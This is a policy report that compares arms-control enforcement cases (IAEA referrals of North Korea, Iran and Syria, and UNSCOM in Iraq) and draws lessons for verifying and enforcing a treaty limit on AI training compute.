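# Arms-control enforcement precedents and what they offer an AI treaty

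## How arms-control treaties are enforced and what an AI limit is

In arms control, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons and try to check that the others comply. The best-known agreements are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of these regimes for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that outright violations are rare but very damaging. People who want international limits on AI often cite arms control as proof that such limits can work. The strength of that proof depends largely on what happened in the rare cases when one state suspected another of cheating and someone had to respond.

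### From suspicion to remedy

Specialists distinguish verification from enforcement. Verification is collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its treaty obligations, and enforcement is whatever others do to stop, reverse or penalise a suspected or confirmed violation. In practice the two form a sequence of four steps: somebody detects a suspected breach, a body with authority decides that it is one, somebody imposes a consequence, and the offending state returns to compliance. A regime can do well at one step and still fail completely at the next.

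Another government is often the first to notice a breach. States watch each other through national technical means (satellites and other surveillance tools) and ordinary intelligence work, then decide how much to share. International inspectors have caught some cheating, and a few governments, including Libya's, have admitted their own. But Revill and colleagues note that outsiders, rather than the nuclear inspectorate, have historically detected the significant breaches of its inspection agreements. Satellites help less with chemical and biological weapons because much of the equipment also has civilian uses. When a government keeps its intelligence classified, others can more easily dismiss its accusation as political.

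Deciding whether a suspicion amounts to a breach is only partly a technical matter. Some regimes can issue a formal non-compliance finding, which is a decision by a treaty body that a state has broken its obligations. Specialist staff write the technical report, but government delegates make the decision, and they have discretion. Minor breaches that result from confusion or from different readings of the treaty are often not labeled non-compliance. Nuclear officials did not apply the term to breaches by Egypt and South Korea, for instance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to write such a report. When Cuba accused the United States of "biological aggression" in 1997, the treaty's parties held a formal consultation. Both governments were satisfied with how it went, but the outcome was ambiguous.

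The consequences of violating an arms-control treaty range from mild to severe. A treaty body can offer technical help to a state whose national laws fall short. Other states can publicly condemn the offender, restrict trade with it or pursue individuals, as French and German prosecutors reportedly have over chemical attacks in Syria. Treaty bodies can also suspend a member's privileges, but they can do little more themselves. Serious cases go to the UN Security Council or to states willing to act alone, and the response can be sanctions or, at the extreme, military strikes.

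None of this automatically brings a state back into compliance, and attempts to do so have relied heavily on negotiation. The United States concluded the 1994 Agreed Framework to bring North Korea back into compliance with its nuclear obligations. Russia and the United States worked out how to destroy Syria's declared chemical weapons, which specialists did partly at sea. Revill and colleagues conclude from such cases that international organisations helped but interested states led, and that nothing guarantees any state will care enough to lead the next time.

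Speed matters at every step, because a correct finding is of little use if the cheating state already has what it wanted. This report therefore judges each historical case by how far it got through the four steps and how long it took. Four mechanisms make up most of the record: referral by the International Atomic Energy Agency to the UN Security Council, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in Iraq from 1991 to 1998, the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, and challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

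### The institutions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the NPT, every party except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The state declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets the agency draw conclusions about undeclared material. The agency's staff report problems to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can call on a state to correct the problem, withdraw the agency's assistance and report the state to the Security Council. A working paper from the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements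 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes this as a division of labour in which the agency verifies and states enforce.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does a similar job for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. The convention bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the great powers, whereas the NPT has separate rules for its five nuclear powers. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat has checked the destruction of declared stockpiles and inspects civilian chemical plants. An Executive Council of 41 states and, above it, a Conference of all members make the political decisions. The Conference can restrict or suspend a violator's rights under the treaty and can recommend, but not order, collective measures by the other members. It must bring especially serious cases to the UN.

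The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the UN General Assembly elects for two-year terms. All UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and only the Council can impose binding penalties on all states. This makes a referral (a treaty body's report of a case to the Council) important. But the Council is a political body, not a court, and it has no duty to act on a referral and no deadline for deciding whether to.

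The UN Security Council's power to compel states comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council first determines that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions, such as trade embargoes and asset freezes, or authorise force if it judges that milder measures would not be enough. A treaty violation is neither necessary nor sufficient for that determination, so the Council could in principle act against a dangerous AI project even if no AI treaty existed.

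The usual obstacle is the veto. A substantive resolution needs nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member, though a permanent member can abstain to let a resolution pass without endorsing it. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto penalties against itself. Revill and colleagues conclude that political division has in many cases kept the Council from enforcing weapons treaties reliably, particularly when the accused is a permanent member or a close ally of one. This is close to the central case for an AI limit, because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, both of which are permanent members.

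Judging arms control by the IAEA and the OPCW can also make it look better enforced than it is. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states claim. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, parties can raise concerns with each other but have no binding mechanism. The bottom level has no oversight and is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint and counts every agreement equally, so a minor nineteenth-century pact weighs as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The exact percentage probably matters little, and the trend may matter more. The paper counts 17 new agreements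 with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so an AI treaty with real inspections would go against the recent pattern.

### A suspected cluster of 20,000 chips

An AI limit is a treaty rule that caps or prohibits some AI activity. It might forbid training above a set amount of compute, or wide release of a model before it has passed certain tests. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute is an attractive target for limits because the most capable ("frontier") models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can in principle find and count. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Checking smaller uses would mean intruding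 on lower-performance clusters and even consumer hardware. They also caution that a cap can be fully verifiable and still fail to reduce the danger that prompted it.

Suppose, then, that a treaty obliges its signatories to register every large cluster of AI chips, and caps any single training run at some number of operations. One signatory comes under suspicion of running an unregistered cluster of 20,000 chips. Assume that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the training run achieves 40% of that, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The sum is short:

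- 20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second
- 8 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400 seconds in a day = about 6.9 × 10²³ operations a day

At that rate the cluster reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days and 10²⁶ in about 145. Both numbers are already legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

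These figures are illustrative and tend to overstate the time needed. A speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Newer chips are faster, and chips five times as fast would cut the 145 days to 29. The cluster is also small by current standards. Baker and colleagues put frontier development near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and 200,000 of the slower chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in the same 15 days that 20,000 need for 10²⁵.

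The example contains two breaches, which occur at different times. The first occurs as soon as registration is due and has not been made, whether or not the chips are running. The second occurs only when the count of operations passes the cap, perhaps five months later. A registration rule therefore gives the other parties grounds to act before the dangerous computation is finished. How much time they have depends on when they notice the site. If a rival's analysts spot it on day 60, a cap of 10²⁶ operations leaves them 85 days to persuade a treaty body, get a decision and enforce it. If the cap is 10²⁵, the site will have passed it six weeks before they spot it.

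The four steps work somewhat differently for this cluster than for a weapons plant. Detection may be harder, because an operator can spread the chips over several sites. Deciding whether a state has broken the treaty is harder still if the charge is a breach of the cap. Baker and colleagues point out that determining how an owner uses a data centre is much harder than locating it, and the accused state can say that it uses the chips to forecast the weather. The treaty's drafters could make refusing inspection a breach in itself. The available penalties are much the same as in other fields. Restoring compliance is difficult because inspectors can seal or remove chips, but the training run produces a file, and nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

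### AI agreements in late 2026

No binding treaty limits frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it does not cap compute or training. Everything beyond that is voluntary or still a proposal.

The most prominent voluntary agreement is the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which US President Donald Trump and the heads of leading American AI firms signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber,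 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the agreement's statement that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Of the four steps, the signatories have arranged for some detection, by auditors they choose themselves, but for none of the steps that follow. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders, which would at least move the decision outside the companies. Even then, the accord would bind only firms in one country, and no other state would have standing to complain of a breach.

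On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The independent checks are a form of verification, but none of the guardrails caps compute, and the announcement does not mention penalties.

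Krasodomski (2026), in the Chatham House commentary *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the British effort needs the United States and China to join. Their latest summit, held with Russia in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, offered little encouragement. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on peace. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) lists their points of agreement as more refined fuel, less interference from international courts, a reform of the UN by the countries that hold its veto, and a 1985 vow against nuclear war, with no mention of AI.

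## Referral by the IAEA to the UN Security Council

The IAEA has had more practice at handling violations than all other multilateral arms-control bodies combined, as Findlay (2015) observes in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*. By 2015 its staff had reported eight states to the Board of Governors for breaching their safeguards agreements. The Board found six of them in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria) and made no such finding against Egypt or South Korea. It has since made one new finding, against Iran in 2025. Every finding eventually reached the Security Council, but only one referral, that of Iran in 2006, led fairly directly to new UN sanctions. Those sanctions came more than four years after the first public suspicion.

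### How a case reaches the Council

The legal basis for referral is Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1957 Statute. Under it, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who heads the agency and must pass the report to the Board. The Board must then call on the state to correct the breach at once, and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. On paper, each step follows automatically from an inspector's discovery. Findlay calls this "rather naïve", and in practice the people at each level have considerable discretion.

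An inspector who finds something odd usually raises it first with the plant operator or a local official. If that doesn't settle it, the question goes up through the safeguards department to its head, a deputy director general, who decides whether the case is credible enough to take to the Director General. Most oddities have ordinary explanations, such as broken equipment or a cancelled trip. Small ones are the hardest to judge. In North Korea, inspectors initially found a mismatch of 60 grams between the nuclear material they could account for and what the government had reported, which was below the agency's technical threshold of 100 grams for a "discrepancy". Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted to report it anyway because the North Koreans had been evasive and he strongly suspected that there was more. The safeguards staff debated at some length before telling the Director General.

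The Director General can keep a case inside the agency for a while and raise it privately with the state by calling in its ambassador, writing to a minister or flying to the capital. Quiet contact gives a state that has made an honest mistake a chance to fix it without a public record, and it spares the agency embarrassment if its staff are wrong. Reports to the Board can be oral or written, and technical briefings beforehand let the Director General gauge how much the governors will accept. Since 2003 the staff have not considered themselves bound to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports. Findlay thinks this was the right decision because it keeps the staff neutral and makes governments take responsibility for the accusation. But it also means that the Board can have a damning technical report for years without acting on it.

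The Board decides by simple majority, and no state has a veto. Its discretion comes partly from a difference between two texts. The Statute obliges the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, but under Article 19 of the standard NPT safeguards agreement, the Board "may" report a state if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. Article 19 also lowers the burden of proof, since the Board only has to show that inspectors cannot rule out diversion, not that it happened.

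Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance either. The agency's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which is circular. Findlay doubts that a better definition would help, because the disputed cases are the ambiguous ones and people would argue over how to apply it. This flexibility leads to uneven treatment. South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, and had separated a trace of plutonium in an earlier experiment. In November 2004 the Board recorded its serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. Leniency was defensible because South Korea had admitted the experiments and the quantities were minute, but Iranian officials could reasonably ask what the threshold for referral was.

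The agency can also request a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections, when a state's information is inadequate. If the state refuses, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" and demand it without delay. The agency has rarely used special inspections. Crail, in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, counts two by 2011: Romania in 1992, at the Romanian government's own request, and North Korea in 1993.

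The agency's own penalties are weak. The Board can withdraw assistance and ask for the return of equipment and materials that the agency has supplied. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference of all members can also suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Much of the assistance is for uses such as medicine and farming, and a government that badly wants a bomb will give up that assistance. The Board suspended all non-medical aid to North Korea on 10 June 1994, and three days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency.

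Only the Security Council can impose stronger measures, and it can also give the inspectors wider powers. Findlay points out that the Statute uses the word "report" rather than "refer", so the Board keeps the case, and its inspectors continue to work and report to it. Under a little-noticed provision of the Statute, Article III.B.4, the agency also notifies the Council of any question within the Council's competence. Findlay suggests that this provision could be used when suspicions are strong but the evidence isn't conclusive, or when a state leaves the NPT while working toward a weapon.

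### Iraq, Romania, North Korea and Libya

The Board made its first finding of non-compliance on 18 July 1991, against Iraq. Inspectors working under the Gulf War ceasefire terms had uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, parts of it at a site the agency had been visiting for years. The Council condemned the violation within a month, in Resolution 707. That speed is weak evidence of how the Council treats an ordinary referral, because Iraq had just lost a war and was already under a near-total embargo. The Council had already used its strongest measures, so the referral added only a legal condemnation.

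In Romania's 1992 case, the government that had replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship invited IAEA inspectors in to expose the dictatorship's secret separation of a very small amount of plutonium. The matter was closed by the time the Director General reported it orally to the Board. The Security Council was told for information only and had no action to take.

North Korea was the first state to resist. It had accepted safeguards in April 1992, and within months the inspectors' samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had produced. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that looked like nuclear waste stores. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance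 and report it to the Council.

The Council's main response was Resolution 825 on 11 May, which asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and contained no penalty. China abstained. Bilateral bargaining with the United States did change North Korea's behaviour for a time. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, and under the Agreed Framework of October 1994 it froze plutonium production for about eight years. The referral may have helped by making the crisis harder to ignore, but it is difficult to credit the Council with much more.

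When the Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that in 1993, and the other parties have never formally settled whether the argument was valid. On 12 February the Board reported North Korea to the Council again, by 31 votes to none with 2 abstentions, a stronger majority than in 1993. The Council discussed the case in April and took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the first referral.

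Libya shows how mild a referral can be. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. On 10 March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance by consensus and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while praising its cooperation. In April the Council welcomed Libya's decision. A finding of non-compliance therefore need not lead to punishment, which is a useful precedent for any treaty meant to encourage states to confess violations. But the case is weak evidence about enforcement, since Libya had already decided to comply.

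### Iran from suspicion to sanctions, 2002 to 2010

Iran is the only state against which the procedure ran roughly as its designers intended, with inspectors reporting to the Board, the Board referring the case to the Council, and the Council imposing sanctions. On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group named two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions well before then, so measuring the process from that date makes it look quicker than it was.

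| Step | Date | Days since 14 August 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 1,137 |
| Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 1,270 |
| Council demands a halt to enrichment (Resolution 1696) | 31 July 2006 | 1,447 |
| Council imposes first sanctions (Resolution 1737) | 23 December 2006 | 1,592 |

Most of the delay occurred at the IAEA in Vienna. Inspectors had established by November 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for some 18 years, but the Board took almost two more years to find Iran in non-compliance. It held back mainly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and a finding would probably have ended the talks. The wait had some benefit, because Iran suspended enrichment for much of it. The Board acted only after Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005. It made the finding in September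 but put off reporting Iran to the Council, which gave Iran another four months to back down. Instead, Iran restarted enrichment research in January 2006.

The Council then took another 322 days to impose sanctions after the referral. The last 145 of those days passed between its demand in July and its first sanctions in December. That happens to be how long the hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips would need to reach 10²⁶ operations. Over the full 1,592 days, the cluster could finish ten such training runs and most of an eleventh.

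Resolution 1737 banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of listed people and firms. Russia and China voted for it after bargaining that exempted the Russian-built power reactor at Bushehr. Resolution 1747 (March 2007) then barred Iranian arms exports, Resolution 1803 (March 2008) sanctioned more people and firms and encouraged cargo inspections, and Resolution 1929 (June 2010) banned the sale of heavy weapons to Iran and set up a Panel of Experts, independent investigators who would report on breaches. Russia and China supported all three, but Brazil and Turkey voted against the 2010 resolution.

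The sanctions did not stop the programme. In early 2006 Iran was starting up a test line of 164 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000. Defenders of the sanctions argue, plausibly, that the UN resolutions gave legal cover to the much harsher American and European measures of 2010 to 2012, and that these measures helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal. If so, the remedy came nine years after the referral and through negotiation.

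### Syria and the fifteen-year finding

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair al Zour, in the Syrian desert. The United States told the IAEA in April 2008 that the building had been a nearly finished reactor. Syria denied this. The Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* recounts that Syria obstructed the investigation and later cleared the site. On 24 May 2011 the agency's staff concluded that the building "was very likely a nuclear reactor". On 9 June the agency's Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions.

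Crail recorded two kinds of objection at the time. Diplomats from abstaining governments thought "very likely" was too thin a basis and disliked how much the case rested on American intelligence. Russia argued that whatever Syria had done, the site no longer existed and so could not threaten international peace. Some former officials blamed the agency's own caution. Heinonen, who had led the Syrian investigation until 2010, thought it should have demanded a special inspection, and Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the safeguards department, said that Syria's refusal of one would have given the referral much more substance. Russia and China had both voted against the referral, three of the abstaining governments held seats on the Council, and the Council took no action.

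The staff were right about the reactor. Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and in August 2026 the new government took inspectors to Deir Ezzor and to a second, previously undisclosed location. *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed a near-complete reactor and found a plant that had made the reactor's fuel and about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, told Zappei that there was still no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea. On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the 2011 finding by consensus.

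Britain's delegate told the Board that the case showed the regime could settle even the oldest disputes "when States engage constructively with the Agency" (Farrey 2026, *Syria*). Syria met that condition because its government fell, and neither the Board nor the Council brought that about. The finding's one lasting effect was to keep the question formally open for fifteen years, which gave the new government a reason to answer it and something to gain from doing so.

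### Iran's second referral

On the day it closed the Syrian case, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the second time, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against.

The wording of the resolutions shows that the Board made the finding behind this referral on 12 June 2025 and restated it on 10 June 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025), the 2025 text began with the word "Finds" and declared that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. The 2026 resolution, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" that conclusion and regrets that Iran had not remedied the breach in the 12 months since. However, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding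 to June 2026, and IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) mentions findings in both June 2025 and June 2026.

The date of the finding weakens Iran's defence. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding, and the United States joined in later that month. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, as saying that what others call non-compliance stems from those attacks. This would be a serious argument if the Board had first made its finding in 2026, but the attacks can explain only Iran's later refusals of access. The original charge concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain for years before the bombing.

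The referral came 454 days after the finding. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of the resolution's sponsors, Britain, France, Germany and the United States, explains the delay. It says the Board chose not to report Iran in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran a chance to cooperate. Cooperation got worse over this period. After the strikes, Iran allowed inspectors into undamaged sites such as Bushehr but not the bombed ones, and in the last reporting period before the September vote it gave them no access to any facility. The agency last verified Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium before the strikes. It put the amount at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, and its Director General, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, as Liechtenstein (2026)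 reports in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*.

The referral could add little. The UN sanctions of 2006 to 2010, suspended under the 2015 deal, had already returned in September 2025 through the snapback. Any further measure would need Russia and China not to use their vetoes, which ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) judged unlikely on the day of the vote. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) describes how, eight days later, the two countries blocked the renewal of the Panel of Experts on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it. Russia's delegation maintained that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest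 Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but it cannot overturn one. When the Council met on the referral in late October, Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026).

### Is the Board more divided than it was?

In 2015, Findlay described the Board as a group of governments with divergent interests and allegiances. The votes up to that year suggest that it was becoming more divided, but later votes make that trend less clear.

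| Date | State | Decision | For–against–abstaining | China | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1993 | North Korea | Finding and referral | 28–2–4 | Against | For |
| February 2003 | North Korea | Further finding and referral | 31–0–2 | For | Abstained |
| March 2004 | Libya | Finding, report for information | Consensus | – | – |
| September 2005 | Iran | Finding | 22–1–12 | Abstained | Abstained |
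| February 2006 | Iran | Referral | 27–3–5 | For | For |
| June 2011 | Syria | Finding and referral | 17–6–11 | Against | Against |
| June 2025 | Iran | Finding | 19–3–11 | Against | Against |
| September 2026 | Iran | Referral | 23–3–8 | Against | Against |

The 2011 resolution on Syria received the smallest share of votes in favour, with support from just under half of the Board's 35 members. The 2026 referral got 66%, below the 77% for Iran's first referral but slightly above the 63% for the 2005 finding. Comparing across decades is a bit risky because the Board's membership rotates and some cases are stronger than others.

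The Board's votes on Iran in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 are easier to compare, because members take their seats each autumn and the same 35 governments were on the Board for all three. The November resolution passed by 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The June vote was 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, and the September vote was 23 to 3 with 8. Support rose each time, even though the last resolution was the most serious, and the same three governments opposed all of them. On this evidence, the Board was becoming less divided, at least about Iran.

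China and Russia both supported Iran's first referral in 2006 and voted for sanctions ten months later, but they have opposed every contested finding or referral since. Two opposing votes seldom change the outcome on the IAEA Board, which decides by majority, but China and Russia can each veto action in the Security Council. Their votes on the Board are therefore a better guide than the size of its majority to whether a referral will achieve anything.

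### Signal or politicisation

The four governments that sponsored the 2026 referral argued that the Board had no choice, because the Statute obliges it to report any breach it finds. In the UK government's text, they called the step "necessary to send the message that safeguards obligations are not optional". They presented the resolution as narrow and said it left diplomacy open.

Russia, China and Iran replied in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis and risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". He also accused the United States of breaking a memorandum the two sides had signed a week after the Board's June resolution (Najafi, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*). Baghaei told Iranian television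 that roughly a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, which is accurate (12 of 35, counting one member that could not vote because it was behind on its dues).

The sponsors have the better case on the narrow legal point, because the Board made its finding under Article XII.C, which uses the word "shall". But they weakened their argument by deferring the report for 15 months, since a duty that a majority can postpone five times for diplomatic reasons looks a lot like a choice. In their own statement, they described the timing as an exercise of patience.

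The complaint about politicisation is harder to dismiss, but it is weaker than critics suggest. The Statute gives the decision to a board of governments, so politics was part of the design, and Russia and China voted to refer Iran in 2006 without objecting in principle. The 2026 referral was unusual because the lead sponsor, the United States, was at war with Iran and had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the same week as the vote. A government in Iran's position has little reason to treat such a finding as neutral, and would understandably worry about telling inspectors exactly where its uranium is.

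There is little evidence that the signal sent by a referral has ever, by itself, changed the behaviour of the state it named. Romania and Libya had already decided to cooperate, North Korea left the treaty, Iran built more centrifuges, and Syria stonewalled until the Assad government fell. The signal may have done more to deter other governments that were tempted to cheat. Such deterrence would leave no trace in the Board's records, so this part of the sponsors' argument could be true, but nobody has a good way to check.

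## UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

When the IAEA referred North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Security Council, the Council had to build pressure almost from nothing, if it could agree on any. But when it created UNSCOM in 1991, Iraq had already been defeated and was under embargo. The Council let UNSCOM go anywhere in Iraq and destroy the prohibited weapons it found. Under that pressure Iraq gave up its weapons, but it destroyed many of them in secret, so neither Iraq nor the inspectors could later prove they were gone. In 2003 the United States led an invasion with the stated aim of removing weapons that no longer existed.

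### Terms for a defeated state

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 687 (1991)* under Chapter VII on 3 April 1991, five weeks after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. The resolution required Iraq to "unconditionally accept" the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of all its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and the facilities that made them. UNSCOM would supervise this, and the IAEA would do the same for nuclear weapons with UNSCOM's help.

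Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of everything on the list. The UN Secretary-General had 45 days to submit a plan, and once the Council approved it, UNSCOM had another 45 days to form, inspect the sites and take possession of the weapons. The drafters evidently expected the work to take a few months, but it went on for more than seven years, and UNSCOM never certified that it was finished.

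Two provisions gave the inspectors their leverage. The first let UNSCOM inspect any location it named, in addition to the sites Iraq declared. The second, paragraph 22, kept the ban on buying Iraqi goods (above all oil) in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. However much Iraq did to comply, any permanent member could therefore use its veto to prolong the embargo, rather than to shield Iraq from it.

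Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that on 18 April Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme. The declaration was badly incomplete. In August the Council responded with *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, which demanded full disclosure and "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or piece of equipment. In October it adopted Resolution 715, which approved plans for long-term monitoring to prevent Iraq from rebuilding what it had lost. Iraq refused to acknowledge Resolution 715 until November 1993, when it apparently hoped that doing so would lead the Council to lift the sanctions.

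Iraq did not negotiate these terms the way states negotiate a treaty. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, points out that a breach of Resolution 687 would have voided the ceasefire and returned Iraq to war. The embargo was also unusually painful because Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war. Only a desperate government would accept such terms in peacetime.

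### How the inspectors worked

UNSCOM had to find and destroy the banned weapons Iraq already had, and then make sure it did not build more. Its main tool for the first task was a "material balance", in which inspectors listed everything Iraq had made or imported of a given weapon and tried to match it with everything Iraq had fired, lost or destroyed. According to UNSCOM's final report, issued under the title *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), Iraq alone was responsible for supplying the evidence for both totals.

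Because so much of that evidence was false, the inspectors also interviewed staff, searched computers, dug up the remains of missiles and sent samples to foreign laboratories. The country that had sold Iraq its long-range missiles gave the inspectors engine serial numbers, which proved essential. American U-2 surveillance planes photographed Iraq from August 1991, and UNSCOM had its own surveillance helicopters from June 1992. Iraq maintained for years that it had destroyed certain missile launchers in July 1991, but UNSCOM found no sign of this in aerial images from that month, and Iraq then changed the date to October.

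Monitoring started in earnest in 1994 and eventually covered more than 300 sites, including breweries and drug factories that could have made biological agents. UNSCOM could not feasibly watch every activity at every site. For missiles, it chose about 50 "check points", stages of production that a critical component had to pass through, such as shaping combustion chambers. It installed 74 cameras at 15 missile facilities and could watch the images from its centre in Baghdad. Tamper-proof tags showed whether anyone had moved machinery, and tags on several thousand permitted missiles showed whether anyone had altered them. From 1996 Iraq and its suppliers had to report imports of relevant equipment, and the inspectors could destroy an unreported item if Iraq had no adequate explanation for it.

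UNSCOM used its powers less fully than the resolutions allowed. Out of respect for Iraq's defence concerns, it checked tagged missiles no more than three times a year, selected up to 10% of them each time and gave Iraq the list ten days in advance. It also agreed at first not to tag a type of anti-aircraft missile. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had secretly been converting missiles of this type to hit targets on the ground, and UNSCOM tagged them the following year. Iraqi security services followed the inspectors and often seem to have predicted when and where they would make surprise visits.

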